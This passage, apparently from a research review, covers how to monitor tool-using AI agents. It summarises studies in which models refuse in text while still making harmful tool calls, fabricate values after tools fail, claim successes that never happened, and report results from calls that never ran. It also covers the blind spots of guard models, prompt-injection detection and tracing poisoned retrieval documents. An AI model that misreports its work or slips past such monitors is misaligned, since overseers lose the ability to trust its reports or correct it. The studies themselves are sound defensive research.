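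### Refusals and web retrieval

In *Before Retrieval Begins* (October 2026), Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy did measure a rate within the same turn. They gave seven open-weight models a single tool that fetched the page at a given web address. Each of the 296 harmful requests asked the model to use a page for a harmful purpose, and was paired with a harmless request to summarise the same page. The models called the tool for between 8% and 90% of the harmful requests, and for at least 95% of the harmless ones.

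Of the 1,274 calls the models made for harmful requests, 33.6% came with a written refusal in the same turn. The share ranged from zero for Mistral 7B to 46.6% for Mistral Nemo 12B. Nawal and colleagues conclude that a refusal in the final response does not show that the model withheld the call. The 33.6% figure is less direct evidence for this than the GAP benchmark, because it covers text written alongside the call, before the page came back. After a call, the final response was harmful 74.5% of the time on average across models. An output monitor might therefore catch many of these runs by reading the final response, even though the earlier text was a refusal.

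Fetching a public page may also be harmless. In this experiment, the danger was mostly in the model's answer, which sometimes needed no tool call. Mistral 7B called the tool for only 23 of the 296 harmful requests, but 176 of its other 273 replies were harmful. An output monitor could have caught those 176 replies, but a monitor that read only the tool-call log would have missed them all and made Mistral 7B look like the safest of the seven models.

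### Possible causes inside the models

Cartagena and Teixeira propose a "dual pathway" hypothesis, which they say is untested. They suggest that safety training mostly rewards models for the text they write, so the process that selects tool calls may be partly separate and less affected by that training. The safety prompt raised TC-safe rates by 15 to 42 points, which contradicts one of their supporting arguments, that safety prompts increased refusals but left TC-safe rates unchanged. The comparison they cite for that argument, between runs with and without blocking, doesn't test the effect of prompts.

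The studies of open-weight models looked for the cause more directly, in the models' internal states. Each state is a long list of numbers. Researchers can average the states for harmful requests and for harmless ones, then use the difference between the two averages as a direction. How far a new state lies along that direction roughly measures how strongly the model's "refusal signal" is active.

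Gupta and colleagues found that this signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models. It also helped predict unsafe calls. In random pairs of one safe and one unsafe run, the signal was lower in the unsafe run 76% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Resetting the signal to its chat level removed 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 13% to 34% of those in the other models. In most of the removed cases, the model made no call at all. At least 80% of the remaining calls were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts. It may not be purely a refusal signal, since removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often in chat.

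*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, September 2026) points to a different explanation. The study tested eight open-weight models on a benchmark of harmful agent tasks. Moving from chat to tool use reduced refusals by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused 94% of requests in chat and 10% with tools. Part of the drop appeared as soon as the prompt listed the tools, even with an instruction to answer in prose.

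When tools were present, the models' internal states still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the models refused only when the measured harmfulness was much higher than the level that triggered refusal in chat. Rodríguez and colleagues also found that tools shifted the internal state along the direction for harm, but no more than along random directions. The weaker signal in Gupta and colleagues' experiment may therefore partly reflect a general effect of adding tools to the prompt, although the two studies mostly used different models.

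Nawal and colleagues tested how closely refusing in text is linked to withholding a tool call. Strengthening or weakening a text-refusal signal changed the rate of calls in four of seven models, but the effect ranged from a fall of 71.4 percentage points to a rise of 11.9. Replacing the requested action, such as "explain how to produce", with a neutral phrase changed the rate of calls by 19 points on average, while replacing the topic changed it by 8.

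They also trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with helpful answers, with no tool calls in the training data. In three models, calls for harmful requests fell by 20, 55 and 62 points, while the models still made at least 95% of the harmless calls. A fourth also made fewer harmful calls but stopped making about a fifth of its harmless ones. Two others stopped calling the tool, and one began to repeat tool calls. Each result comes from a single training run, but together they suggest that a model's words and actions are not completely separate, since training on text alone sometimes changed the calls. None of the three studies establishes which stage of a model's original training makes its words and calls differ. The models studied are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the causes may not be the same in GPT-5.2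 or Claude.

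## Experiments on answers that misreport tool results

A forbidden call appears in the tool-call log whatever the reply contains. But when an agent misreports a result, the call may be permitted and the reply may read well, so a monitor can find the error only by comparing the reply with the log. Several studies have measured how often agents misreport results and how many of these errors a check against the log can catch.

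### Breaking tools on purpose

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built RetryRealistic, a test environment where agents work with real files and permissions, real databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each of the 30 tasks has a known right answer and a second way to reach it if one tool fails. In each test, a chosen tool call goes wrong in one of nine ways. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases are temporary, and a retry clears them half the time. The other six faults persist, including "partial success", which returns part of the data with no error message.

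The researchers tested four agents in 2,100 runs with faults. Two agents were built on different sizes of Llama 3.1, one on DeepSeek-V4 and one on Claude Haiku 4.5. A separate model compared each final answer with the correct one. It recorded a fabrication if the answer asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

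Overall, 45.6% of runs ended in a correct answer, 37.1% in an honest failure and 17.3% in a fabrication. DeepSeek fabricated least (5.5%) and the smaller Llama most (25.9%). Claude Haiku found the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated in 19% of runs. The type of fault mattered more than the model, as these six of the nine show:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabrications as a share of all failures |
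|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% | 63% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% | 37% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 16% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% | 37% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% | 20% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% | 14% |

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that partial data leads to fabrication and refused access leads to honest failure. The last column supports this better than the raw rates. Permission errors had the third-highest fabrication rate of the nine faults, and they stand out mainly because agents almost never recovered from them. This was partly because the experiment stopped agents from changing a file's permissions. When that block was removed, DeepSeek's rate of correct answers after permission errors rose from 9.7% to 81.9%.

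Another experiment kept the failing call the same and varied only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after partial data, 19.8% after a valid but empty result and 16% after a denial. In 91% of the runs where a call returned partial or garbled data, the agent repeated that call at most once. Telling agents never to invent values reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but not after partial data, where it went from 38% to 40%. The instruction gives an agent no reason to act differently if it hasn't detected that data is missing.

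### Failures with and without an error message

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper contrast. Each request was for one exact value, such as an account balance, and every tool result was unusable. When the result had the status "error", Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash never misled the user under the main prompt. When the status was "ok" but the value was missing, outdated or unreadable, it misled the user in 3.5% to 45.3% of cases. The rate was highest when "[REDACTED]" appeared in place of the value.

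Truncated results had the lowest of these rates, 3.5%, although partial data was the worst fault in RetryRealistic. Missing data seems to be most dangerous when the remaining data can still pass for an answer. Sethi and colleagues cut the result before the requested value, which left nothing to report, while Kaynar and colleagues left enough rows to sum.

An extra instruction to start each reply with a line marking the retrieval as "OK" or "FAILED" reduced misleading replies from 14.1% to 0.87%. An output monitor could find that line with a simple text search, so a change to the reply's format can provide some of the information a log would. But the model writes the line itself, and would presumably write "OK" above a total from an incomplete table it had treated as complete. The test also contained no usable tool results, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly,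 and the experiment can't show how often the line would raise false alarms.

Ordinary software could issue the warning instead. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a check between the tool and the agent compares each result with a stated expectation. If the result violates the expectation, the check passes on the original result with a note about the violation. This makes silent failures visible, but only for properties that someone specified.

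### Checking an answer against the tool results

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor that can reject a final answer. An early version asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones, because the model was judging something it had no means of verifying. The next version used ordinary code wherever possible, since most tool results are rows, calculator outputs or other structured data. It has four checks:

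1. **Grounding.** Code extracts the main values in the answer and searches for them in the tool results. It vetoes the answer if none of them appears.
2. **Restating.** If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result and checks again.
3. **Recomputing.** If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, code recalculates it from the retrieved rows and vetoes a mismatch. This happens before any grounding veto, because a correct total may not appear in any tool result.
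4. **Drift.** For the remaining answers, a language model checks only whether the agent answered a different question from the one in the task.

A veto comes with a correction, and the agent may revise its answer once, so a mistaken veto need not lose a right answer.

With the monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the drift check, fabrication was 13.4% and correct answers were 54.7%. The benefit was less clear for Claude Haiku than for the other models because its correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points while its fabrications fell by 6.9.

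Some of the improvement may come from better advice rather than from the final checks. Once an error had appeared, the monitor also reviewed each step and could send the agent advice up to five times per run. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents.

The grounding check is also lenient. It vetoes an answer only if none of the answer's values appears in the tool's output, so an answer with one real value and three invented ones passes. "The current balance is #Zx!!" would also pass because the tool did return those characters, although Sethi and colleagues count that answer as a fabrication.

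### A wrong total that matches the log

The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In one example from Kaynar and colleagues, the tool returned half the rows, and the agent added those up correctly but reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The true total was $48,750. "Fabrication" is a harsh word for this, though the claim about "all rows" was false.

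This answer would pass every check. If the agent used the calculator, 32,000 appears in the calculator's result. Recomputing the sum from the rows in the log also gives 32,000. There is no drift, because the agent gave a figure for total revenue, as the task asked.

The monitor acted only after an error, and truncated data produces no error, so it did not intervene in 224 of the 324 runs with truncated data. Checking every answer would not have solved the problem in the revenue example, because the answer agrees with the log.

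A second company's file might contain only the rows that the first agent received. An agent working on that file could leave the same trace, and its answer of 32,000 would be correct. No monitor that reads only the trace can tell the two runs apart. A log check could catch the first agent's error only if the trace contained some other sign of missing rows, such as a row count from an earlier query or a "page 1 of 2" marker.

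An environment record could provide that sign. Suppose the file has 40 rows and the agent received 20. In RetryRealistic, the fault usually damages the result on its way to the agent and leaves the file intact, so counting the rows in the file would expose the gap. Repeating the call would not, because the fault would damage the result again. An ordinary file-server log might not help either, because if it records only the account, the file and the time, it would look the same for 20 rows as for 40. The log would also have to record the number of rows or bytes sent.

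What the log contains also depends on where the operator records the tool result. An entry written before the truncation would contain all 40 rows, while one copied from the model's prompt would contain 20. Comparing the two entries would reveal the truncation without access to the file. If the file had lost half its rows before the agent opened it, neither comparison would show the loss, and an investigator would need an independent source, such as the company's bank records.

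### False claims of success

An environment record is also the most direct way to check an agent's claim that it changed something. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that confirms a $686 refund when the database has no record of it. Advani studied 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight models. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 (36%) ended with a claim of success. The share was 45% for airlines and 47% for shops but only 3% for telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the outcome independently. Only one setting allowed this check, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

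Language models that read whole runs were poor at finding these false claims. Advani measured them by AUROC, which here is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best of the five models scored 0.64. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on unseen tasks. It did about as well with only the closing message as with the full run, which seems to favour output monitors.

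That result probably overstates how well such classifiers detect false successes. Advani labelled a failed run as a false success only if its closing message contained phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed". Real successes could end in any wording, so the classifier may partly have learned the labelling rule. Hiding the 30 main trigger words barely changed its score, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it, because the classifier could still rely on other words that tend to accompany those phrases. The score also fell to 0.70 or below when Advani trained the classifier on airline runs and tested it on shop runs, or the reverse. For high-stakes uses, Advani recommends checking the agent's claims directly against the state of the system.

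### Results with no call behind them

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 agents with simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. In 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, the agent reported a result without having called any tool. The rule used to detect these cases probably undercounts them.

The test software caused much of this problem. Models often wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same response, and the software accepted the answer and ended the run before executing the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs with no executed call. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software, but in 93.5% with its built-in function calling. The rates therefore depend on the software as well as the model.

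Grading answers by their text alone can hide the problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when Gurram matched words in its answers against descriptions of the tasks, but 5.6% on the same runs when a program checked its tool calls, their arguments, the resulting changes and the values in its answers.

A complete tool-call log makes it easy to catch an answer that reports a result from a call that never ran. If a reply gives a temperature, for example, the log should contain a weather call. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a way to make the log harder to fake. The software that runs each tool signs a receipt with a key that the model doesn't have, so the model cannot produce a valid receipt for a call that never ran. But a valid receipt can still be attached to the wrong claim. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by linking each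 claim to its exact place in the answer, the source passage it is based on and the steps that led to it.

Even a real call with an accurately reported result can lead to a wrong answer. Gurram changed one argument in an agent's first call, for example from London to Manchester, and let the run continue. Errors rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. When the altered call ran without problems, they rose from 26.3% to 71%. The temperature in the answer can match the log, so a grounding check would pass it. To catch the error, a monitor would have to compare the city in the call with the city in the request. A panel of three language models detected a rise in errors of only 2.5 percentage points, because it compared the answers with task descriptions such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which contain no temperature.

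### Comparing monitors with simpler rules

Gurram also tested a simple monitor that reads the trace during a run and withholds the answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contains a number that appears in no tool result. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld a third of all answers, which reduced the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%, as graded by word matching. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have reduced the share to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from choosing the right answers to withhold.

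Stricter grading removed even that advantage. The monitor withheld answers on 186 tasks, of which the unmonitored agent had got 100 wrong. About 130 wrong answers would be expected if the same number of tasks were picked at random, though part of this gap may be chance variation between runs. The rule about numbers also wrongly flagged list numbering and parts of dates. In another test, the agent's prompt included the arguments each tool accepts. This removed most malformed calls, and with them most of the errors the monitor was good at spotting, and the monitor again did worse than random.

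The monitor also cannot catch a reported result when no tool was called, because it has no tool result to compare with the answer. This is a weakness of the monitor's rules rather than of the log, since a rule could flag any reported result that has no matching call.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, made a similar comparison for monitors that detect failed runs. Failed runs are often longer than successful ones. In 660 simulated customer-service runs, the number of steps alone detected failure with an AUROC of 0.716, and transcript length did so with 0.640. The pattern was unstable, with length scoring 0.740 for airlines but 0.456, slightly worse than guessing, for shops. A detector that used the agent's internal states reached 0.787, but only 0.679 after an adjustment for length.

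Position has an even larger effect on attempts to name the step where a run went wrong. On three sets of failed runs, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. In most of these failures, the agent gave up, and the label by convention marked the point where it gave up. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures and found that only 66 (11%) contained an action that made the task impossible to complete. On those 66, the accuracy of always naming the last step was close to chance.

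On Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents, six of ten published results clearly beat the best of three simple rules. The strongest method found the right step in 51.6% of cases on one part of the benchmark, while always naming the first step was right in 15.9%. Run length and step position therefore explain much, but not all, of the reported success. The same comparison would be useful for guard models trained on agent runs.

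Even a detector that beats these rules raises mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif's combined detector caught about 63% of failures and wrongly flagged 10% of successful runs. At those rates, about a quarter of its alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and about 6% would be correct if 1% failed. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to decide which runs people should review first.

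## Tests of monitors that read replies, single calls or whole runs

Detectors like these read finished runs. *RAIL Guard* used the same models and scenarios to compare two checks that act before a call executes, one on the model's text and one on the call itself. The researchers work at Responsible AI Labs and were testing their own system, which they distribute as open-source software.

### Checking the text or checking the call

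The researchers prepared 400 scenarios about payments, health records, email, files and databases, and system administration. Three annotators agreed on safety labels for them. The models attempted the scenarios under four conditions:

- **No guard.** The software ran every call.
- **Text check.** The software evaluated only the model's text, and stopped the tool call if the text failed.
- **Call check.** The software evaluated each proposed call before running it, along with the arguments, the user's request and the agent's reasoning.
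- **Call check with plan repair.** The software also sent its objection back to the agent, which could revise its plan.

The text check reads the same kind of material as an output monitor, but early enough to stop the call.

The table shows the percentage of runs in which an agent carried out an unsafe call.

| Condition | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
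| No guard | 8.0 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| Text check | 7.2 | 14.0 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Call check | 5.2 | 13.2 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Call check with plan repair | 4.4 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 7.1 |

In the headline result, the call check with plan repair reduced unsafe actions by 33% compared with no guard (p = 0.007). Compared with the text check, the reduction was 12%. The call check without plan repair did not differ significantly from the text check (p = 0.744) or from the version with plan repair (p = 0.614).

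The number of runs behind these percentages is unclear. The paper reports 400 runs per model in each condition, or 1,600 per condition, but no whole number of runs out of 400 rounds to 9.6%, 5.6%, 4.4% or 2.4%. Every rate in the table fits 250 runs per model, and the p-values fit about 1,000 runs per condition better than 1,600. With 1,600, an ordinary two-proportion test comparing the text check with no guard would give a p-value of about 0.015, but the paper reports 0.060. Some runs may have failed, or the rates may cover only some of the scenarios.

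With 1,000 runs per condition, the results are compatible with the call check being almost 3 percentage points better than the text check or 2 points worse, so they do not show that the two are equally good.

Claude accounts for much of the text check's reduction in unsafe runs. Assuming each model had 250 runs, the text check lowered the total number of unsafe runs from 106 to 81, and 14 of the 25 fewer unsafe runs were Claude's. For the other three models together, the unsafe rate was 11.5% with no guard, 10% with the text check and 8% with the call check.

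The researchers suggest that text checks suit Claude because it tends not to call a tool when it refuses in text. This doesn't explain the result, because runs in which Claude refuses and makes no call are already safe without a guard. For the text check to help, Claude's text must have contained something objectionable in runs where it did make an unsafe call. For example, it may have described the action openly. A monitor that relies on such descriptions works only if they stay informative, and developers' statements in 2026 indicated that models' written reasoning had become less reliable to monitor.

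The paper also contains two sets of task completion rates. The text gives 70.2% to 71.3% across the four conditions, while a chart caption gives 34% to 38%. Both could be correct if one set counted only legitimate scenarios and the other counted all of them, but the researchers do not explain the difference. Both sets suggest that the guards interfered little with ordinary work. The false alarm rates were 2.0% for the text check, 2.2% for the call check and 1.7% with plan repair.

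Even in the best condition, two-thirds of the unsafe runs remained. In system administration, the unsafe rate fell from 21.5% to 16.5%. Agents revised a plan only 31 times, so plan repair had few chances to help. None of those revisions replaced one unsafe call with another.

### Why refusals with calls were so rare

In the only case where Claude refused a request but still called the tool, the request was to make a Linux password file readable by every user. Claude declined to do that, but called the tool with a narrower setting that let the file's owner and one group read it. The researchers considered that setting inappropriate too, but the case looks more like a half-measure than a flat contradiction between the reply and the call.

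They offer three possible reasons for finding so few cases when there were many in the GAP benchmark: newer models, clearer scenarios and a stricter definition. Newer models cannot be the whole explanation, because both studies tested GPT-5.2. About a fifth of that model's runs in the GAP benchmark were such cases under a neutral prompt, compared with none in this study.

The scenarios probably matter more. GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 69% of its GAP runs under that prompt but carried out an unsafe one in only 8% of these runs, so it had fewer opportunities to contradict itself. But if the same proportion of its unsafe runs had included a refusal, there would still have been about six such runs out of 20.

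Differing definitions may account for the rest. *RAIL Guard* counted a case only if the refusal and the call occurred together, whereas the GAP benchmark also counted refusals that came later, in the final reply. The rarity of simultaneous refusals therefore doesn't show that final replies reliably reflect what an agent did. Most of the unsafe agents here acted without refusing.

### Guards for content and guards for agents

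A monitor may be unable to interpret the material it reads. Many monitors are guard models, language models that label material as safe or unsafe. Content guards, such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, were trained mainly on users' prompts and assistants' replies, while agent guards were trained on records of tool use.

Researchers often score guards by F1, which combines the share of unsafe cases a guard catches (R) with the share of its alarms that are correct (P). The formula is F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R), and the result is usually multiplied by 100.

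*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small version of Qwen3Guard scored between 66 and 86 on eight tests with prompts or replies, but 9.8 on ATBench, a collection of agent runs. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 2 to 9 percentage points on prompts and replies but 49 points on ATBench, where it was confident even when it was wrong. An operator who sent only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would have missed many of its mistakes.

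Pham and colleagues rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, replies, conversations and records of one or more agents, then trained the guard to treat matching versions of a case alike. Its F1 on ATBench rose to 66.4, its confidence gap fell to 8 points, and its scores on prompts and replies barely changed.

The better match between confidence and accuracy is more convincing evidence of progress than the improvement in F1. ATBench has 497 unsafe runs and 503 safe ones, so a guard that flagged every run would also score an F1 of 66.4. F1 alone therefore does not measure how well the new guard separates safe runs from unsafe ones.

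In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) built TS-Bench, a benchmark for testing guards that judge tool calls before they run. Each example is a step, consisting of a proposed call, the user's request, the available tools and everything that has happened so far.

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 85% of the unsafe steps in the part of TS-Bench drawn from the AgentHarm benchmark, where users make harmful requests. It caught only 1.7%, or about six of 352, in the part drawn from AgentDojo, where users make ordinary requests and the danger comes from prompt injections. The text of a harmful request looks harmful, but a bank transfer caused by a prompt injection can look like any other transfer.

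ShieldAgent, an agent guard, had the opposite problem. It caught 97% of the unsafe steps in the AgentDojo part but also flagged about 54% of the 868 harmless ones. Mou and colleagues conclude that many guards react to an injection anywhere in the history, even when the agent's action is harmless. Their own guard, TS-Guard, caught 89% of the unsafe steps and flagged about 7% of the harmless ones.

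*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on both single steps and whole runs. The next table gives accuracy, then F1, for some of these guards. Its first two rows show what a guard would score without reading anything.

| Guard | Whole runs, ATBench | Steps with injections, AgentDojo | Steps with harmful requests, AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 50 / 66 | 29 / 45 | 50 / 67 |
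| Passes everything | 50 / 0 | 71 / 0 | 50 / 0 |
| Qwen3Guard (content) | 53 / 7 | 71 / 0 | 80 / 77 |
| Llama Guard 3 (content) | 48 / 16 | 73 / 26 | 82 / 82 |
| AgentDoG (agent) | 62 / 69 | 54 / 56 | 51 / 67 |
| ShieldAgent (agent) | 65 / 70 | 65 / 61 | 56 / 70 |
| TS-Guard (agent) | 57 / 22 | 92 / 84 | 76 / 76 |
| StepGuard (agent) | 71 / 71 | 96 / 93 | 74 / 75 |
| GPT-5.4 (general model) | 66 / 70 | 94 / 90 | 69 / 76 |

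The content guards could read the history of tool calls, but they did best on harmful requests and did little better on other cases than a monitor that passes everything. Giving a content guard access to the trace therefore does not make it a useful trace monitor.

The agent guards also did poorly on some tests. On steps with harmful requests, AgentDoG scored almost the same as a monitor that flags everything would. TS-Guard judged single steps well but missed most of the unsafe runs in ATBench.

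StepGuard, trained on equal numbers of single steps and whole runs, was the most consistent of the specialised guards. Its training data pair safe and unsafe actions that follow the same history, so it cannot simply learn that certain tools or situations are dangerous. However, Zheng and colleagues based the risk types in those data on ATBench's, which may have raised StepGuard's score on that benchmark.

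They also tested the guards on 100 runs that they took from a separate dataset and labelled by hand. StepGuard classified 82% of them correctly, compared with 57% for AgentDoG and 56% for TS-Guard. It caught 88% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 24% of the safe ones. Half of the safe runs contained an attack that had failed, so the false alarm rate on ordinary work might be lower.

### Harmful content and unsafe tool use

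Content guards may miss unsafe calls because they have learned to recognise a different kind of danger. Jiao and Anderson (2026) tested this in *Agent Safety from Within* with matched pairs of runs, one safe and one unsafe.

The harmful-content test used 258 pairs of runs in which the scenario and tools were the same but the agent behaved differently. In one pair, a user asks how to modify a commercial drone for aggressive use. One agent declines, and the other lists ways to arm the drone. All three guards gave the unsafe run the higher danger score in more than 70% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

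The test for unsafe tool use had 180 pairs in which every message and the final call were identical and only the description of the tool differed. In one pair, an agent logs in to a Twitter account with a tool whose inputs are "username" and "password". In the unsafe version, the inputs are "u" and "p", with no explanation, so the description doesn't show which one should receive the password. The guards did no better than chance on these pairs.

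This is a narrow test of unsafe tool use. The researchers did not run the calls again, so each pair's label is based on a hazard in the tool's description rather than an observed accident. A guard might also reasonably treat the two logins alike, since the agent passes the same password in the same place. The result doesn't show that guards would miss a payment the user never authorised.

Jiao and Anderson also found that a simple measurement of the guards' internal states identified the unsafe member of up to 94% of the tool-use pairs, even though the guards' answers did not. When they made the same change to a tool that the agent never called, a similar measurement in a general-purpose model was close to chance. The measurement therefore seems to respond to the tool in use rather than to any badly written description. The signals for harmful content and unsafe tool use were also largely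 separate, and a measurement designed for one worked less well on the other.

They used this to build a monitor that reads the internal states of a language model as it processes a trace. The model is separate from the agent, so the method also works when the agent's own internals are inaccessible. Averaged over six benchmarks, the simplest version raised the score from 62.3, for the best existing guard, to 80.7. (The score is the average of two F1 values, one for safe runs and one for unsafe runs.)

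Most of that advantage disappeared when the monitor was tested on a benchmark absent from its training data. The simplest version scored 62.6 or 58.3, depending on the model it used, compared with 61.1 for the best existing guard. The most elaborate version scored 65.7 at best. An operator could expect the larger gain only with labelled examples from its own agents.

### Guards on working agents

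Zheng and colleagues put each guard in front of the same working agent, because scores on recorded steps do not show how an agent responds when a guard intervenes.

On AgentDojo, StepGuard reduced successful attacks from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On AgentDyn, another prompt injection benchmark, successful attacks fell from 21.2% to 9.3% and ordinary task completion fell from 73.3% to 66.7%. On AgentHarm, a score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%. ShieldAgent reduced the score to 1.3, but the agent completed only 18.7% of harmless tasks.

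How a guard intervenes also affects how many ordinary tasks the agent completes. Mou and colleagues compared stopping the run with giving the agent the guard's feedback and letting it continue. With no defence, 56.2% of attacks on a GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo succeeded, and the agent completed 26.9% of ordinary tasks. Using TS-Guard to stop runs cut successful attacks to about 1% but lowered task completion to 20.8%. Giving feedback also cut successful attacks to about 1%, and it raised task completion to 42.8%.

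In a test with another agent and benchmark, attacks succeeded 26% of the time when the guard returned only a safety rating, and 7% of the time when it also explained what was wrong with the request or the proposed action. This is a stronger result than *RAIL Guard* found for plan repair, perhaps because most of these tests involved injections. An agent that learns it is following someone else's instruction can return to the user's task, but it has no such task to return to when the unsafe request came from the user.

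### Checks after the action

Some evidence appears only after a call has run. For example, a request to open a file may look harmless, but the file may contain an instruction to the agent. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks actions before and after they happen.

Before making a call, the agent must wait while ClawSentry decides whether to allow it, block it or defer it for review. Simple rules settle most cases, and a language model examines the ambiguous ones. A second reviewer can read files and the session's history but cannot run commands or change anything.

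After a call, ClawSentry analyses the result without making the agent wait. It looks for hidden instructions, exposed secrets, signs of data theft and disguised code. It cannot undo the action or withdraw the result, because common agent software provides no way to do so. It can alert the operator, who may stop the session. A serious finding can also lead to closer scrutiny of the agent's next action, but only if the analysis finishes in time.

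In the supplier case, such a check could flag the white text as soon as the search returned the letter. If the analysis took two seconds and the model took three to propose the email, ClawSentry could examine the email more closely before it went out. If the model took only one second, the alert might arrive after the spreadsheet had been sent. Making the agent wait for every analysis to finish would prevent late alerts but slow down every run.

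ClawSentry also keeps a record of the calls it has denied. Suppose it blocks an agent from deleting a file of credentials, and the agent then writes a script that deletes the same file. If each call were checked separately, the script might look ordinary. ClawSentry compares the effect and target of each new call with those of the denied calls, and sends uncertain matches for review. This gives a gate some of the advantages of reading the whole run.

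Wang and colleagues tested ClawSentry on SkillsSafety, a benchmark of malicious add-on packages for agents. Depending on the agent, attacks succeeded 33.5% to 49.7% of the time without protection and 9.1% to 15% with it. The unprotected figures come from the benchmark's published results rather than new runs. The protected figures reflect all of ClawSentry's checks together, including a review of each package before first use, so they do not show how much the check after the action contributed.

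ClawSentry caused little trouble on clean tasks, where agents still succeeded 98.7% of the time. When a package was malicious, agents completed fewer of their users' tasks with ClawSentry than without it (25% versus 31.7% in a sample of 60 cases).

### False alarms among 100,000 runs

A company can estimate how much work a monitor's false alarms would create. Suppose its agents complete 100,000 runs, of which 100 are bad, and the monitor catches 90% of the bad runs and has the 2.2% false alarm rate that *RAIL Guard* reports for its call check.

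| | Bad runs | Harmless runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 2,198 | 2,288 |
| Passed | 10 | 97,702 | 97,712 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of about 2,290 alarms, or about one in 25, are true. At five minutes per alarm, staff will spend about 190 hours investigating. If the monitor is a gate, it will also interrupt almost 2,200 legitimate runs.

The 90% assumption is generous. In the *RAIL Guard* experiment, the call check reduced unsafe runs by only 27%. A monitor that caught 27 of the 100 bad runs, with the same false alarm rate, would raise 2,225 alarms, of which 27 would be true.

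Checking every call can make the false alarm problem worse. On AgentDojo, the agent guarded by StepGuard made about four calls per task. If each harmless call had an independent 2.2% chance of a false alarm, 8.5% of harmless four-call runs would set off at least one. The company would then have about 8,500 false alarms. Errors within a run are probably related, so the number could be lower.

The false alarm rate would have to be about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be true while the monitor still caught 90 bad runs. Alternatively, the company could use the tool-call log to choose which runs to check. Suppose 5,000 runs sent data outside the company, and 80 of the 100 bad runs were among them. Checking only those runs would produce 72 true alarms and 108 false ones, so 40% of the alarms would be true. But the monitor would never examine the other 20 bad runs.

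## Experiments on tracing bad answers to retrieved documents

As the hotel listing showed, a planted document can make an assistant give a bad answer even when neither the reply nor any tool call looks suspicious. Suppose an employee asks how long the company keeps payroll records, and the assistant answers "Three years" when the correct figure is six. The retrieval trace would show that one of the five passages in the prompt came from a page someone added to the staff handbook last week.

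Finding the retrieved page that caused a wrong answer matters because the page will mislead the next person who asks. Ruling documents out is also useful, since a model can produce the same wrong answer from its training data, and deleting pages wouldn't fix that. Researchers call the search for planted text "traceback". They have tested two main approaches, one that reruns the retrieval and one that works from a log.

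### RAGForensics: repeating the search

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed RAGForensics for services with a button for reporting bad answers. It needs the question, the reported answer, the document collection, and the ability to query the search software and a language model. It doesn't need a retrieval trace. For each report, it works as follows:

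1. It retrieves the passages that best match the question (five in the tests).
2. It asks a language model whether each passage tries to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is correct.
3. It labels a passage as planted if the model's verdict is yes, and as harmless otherwise.
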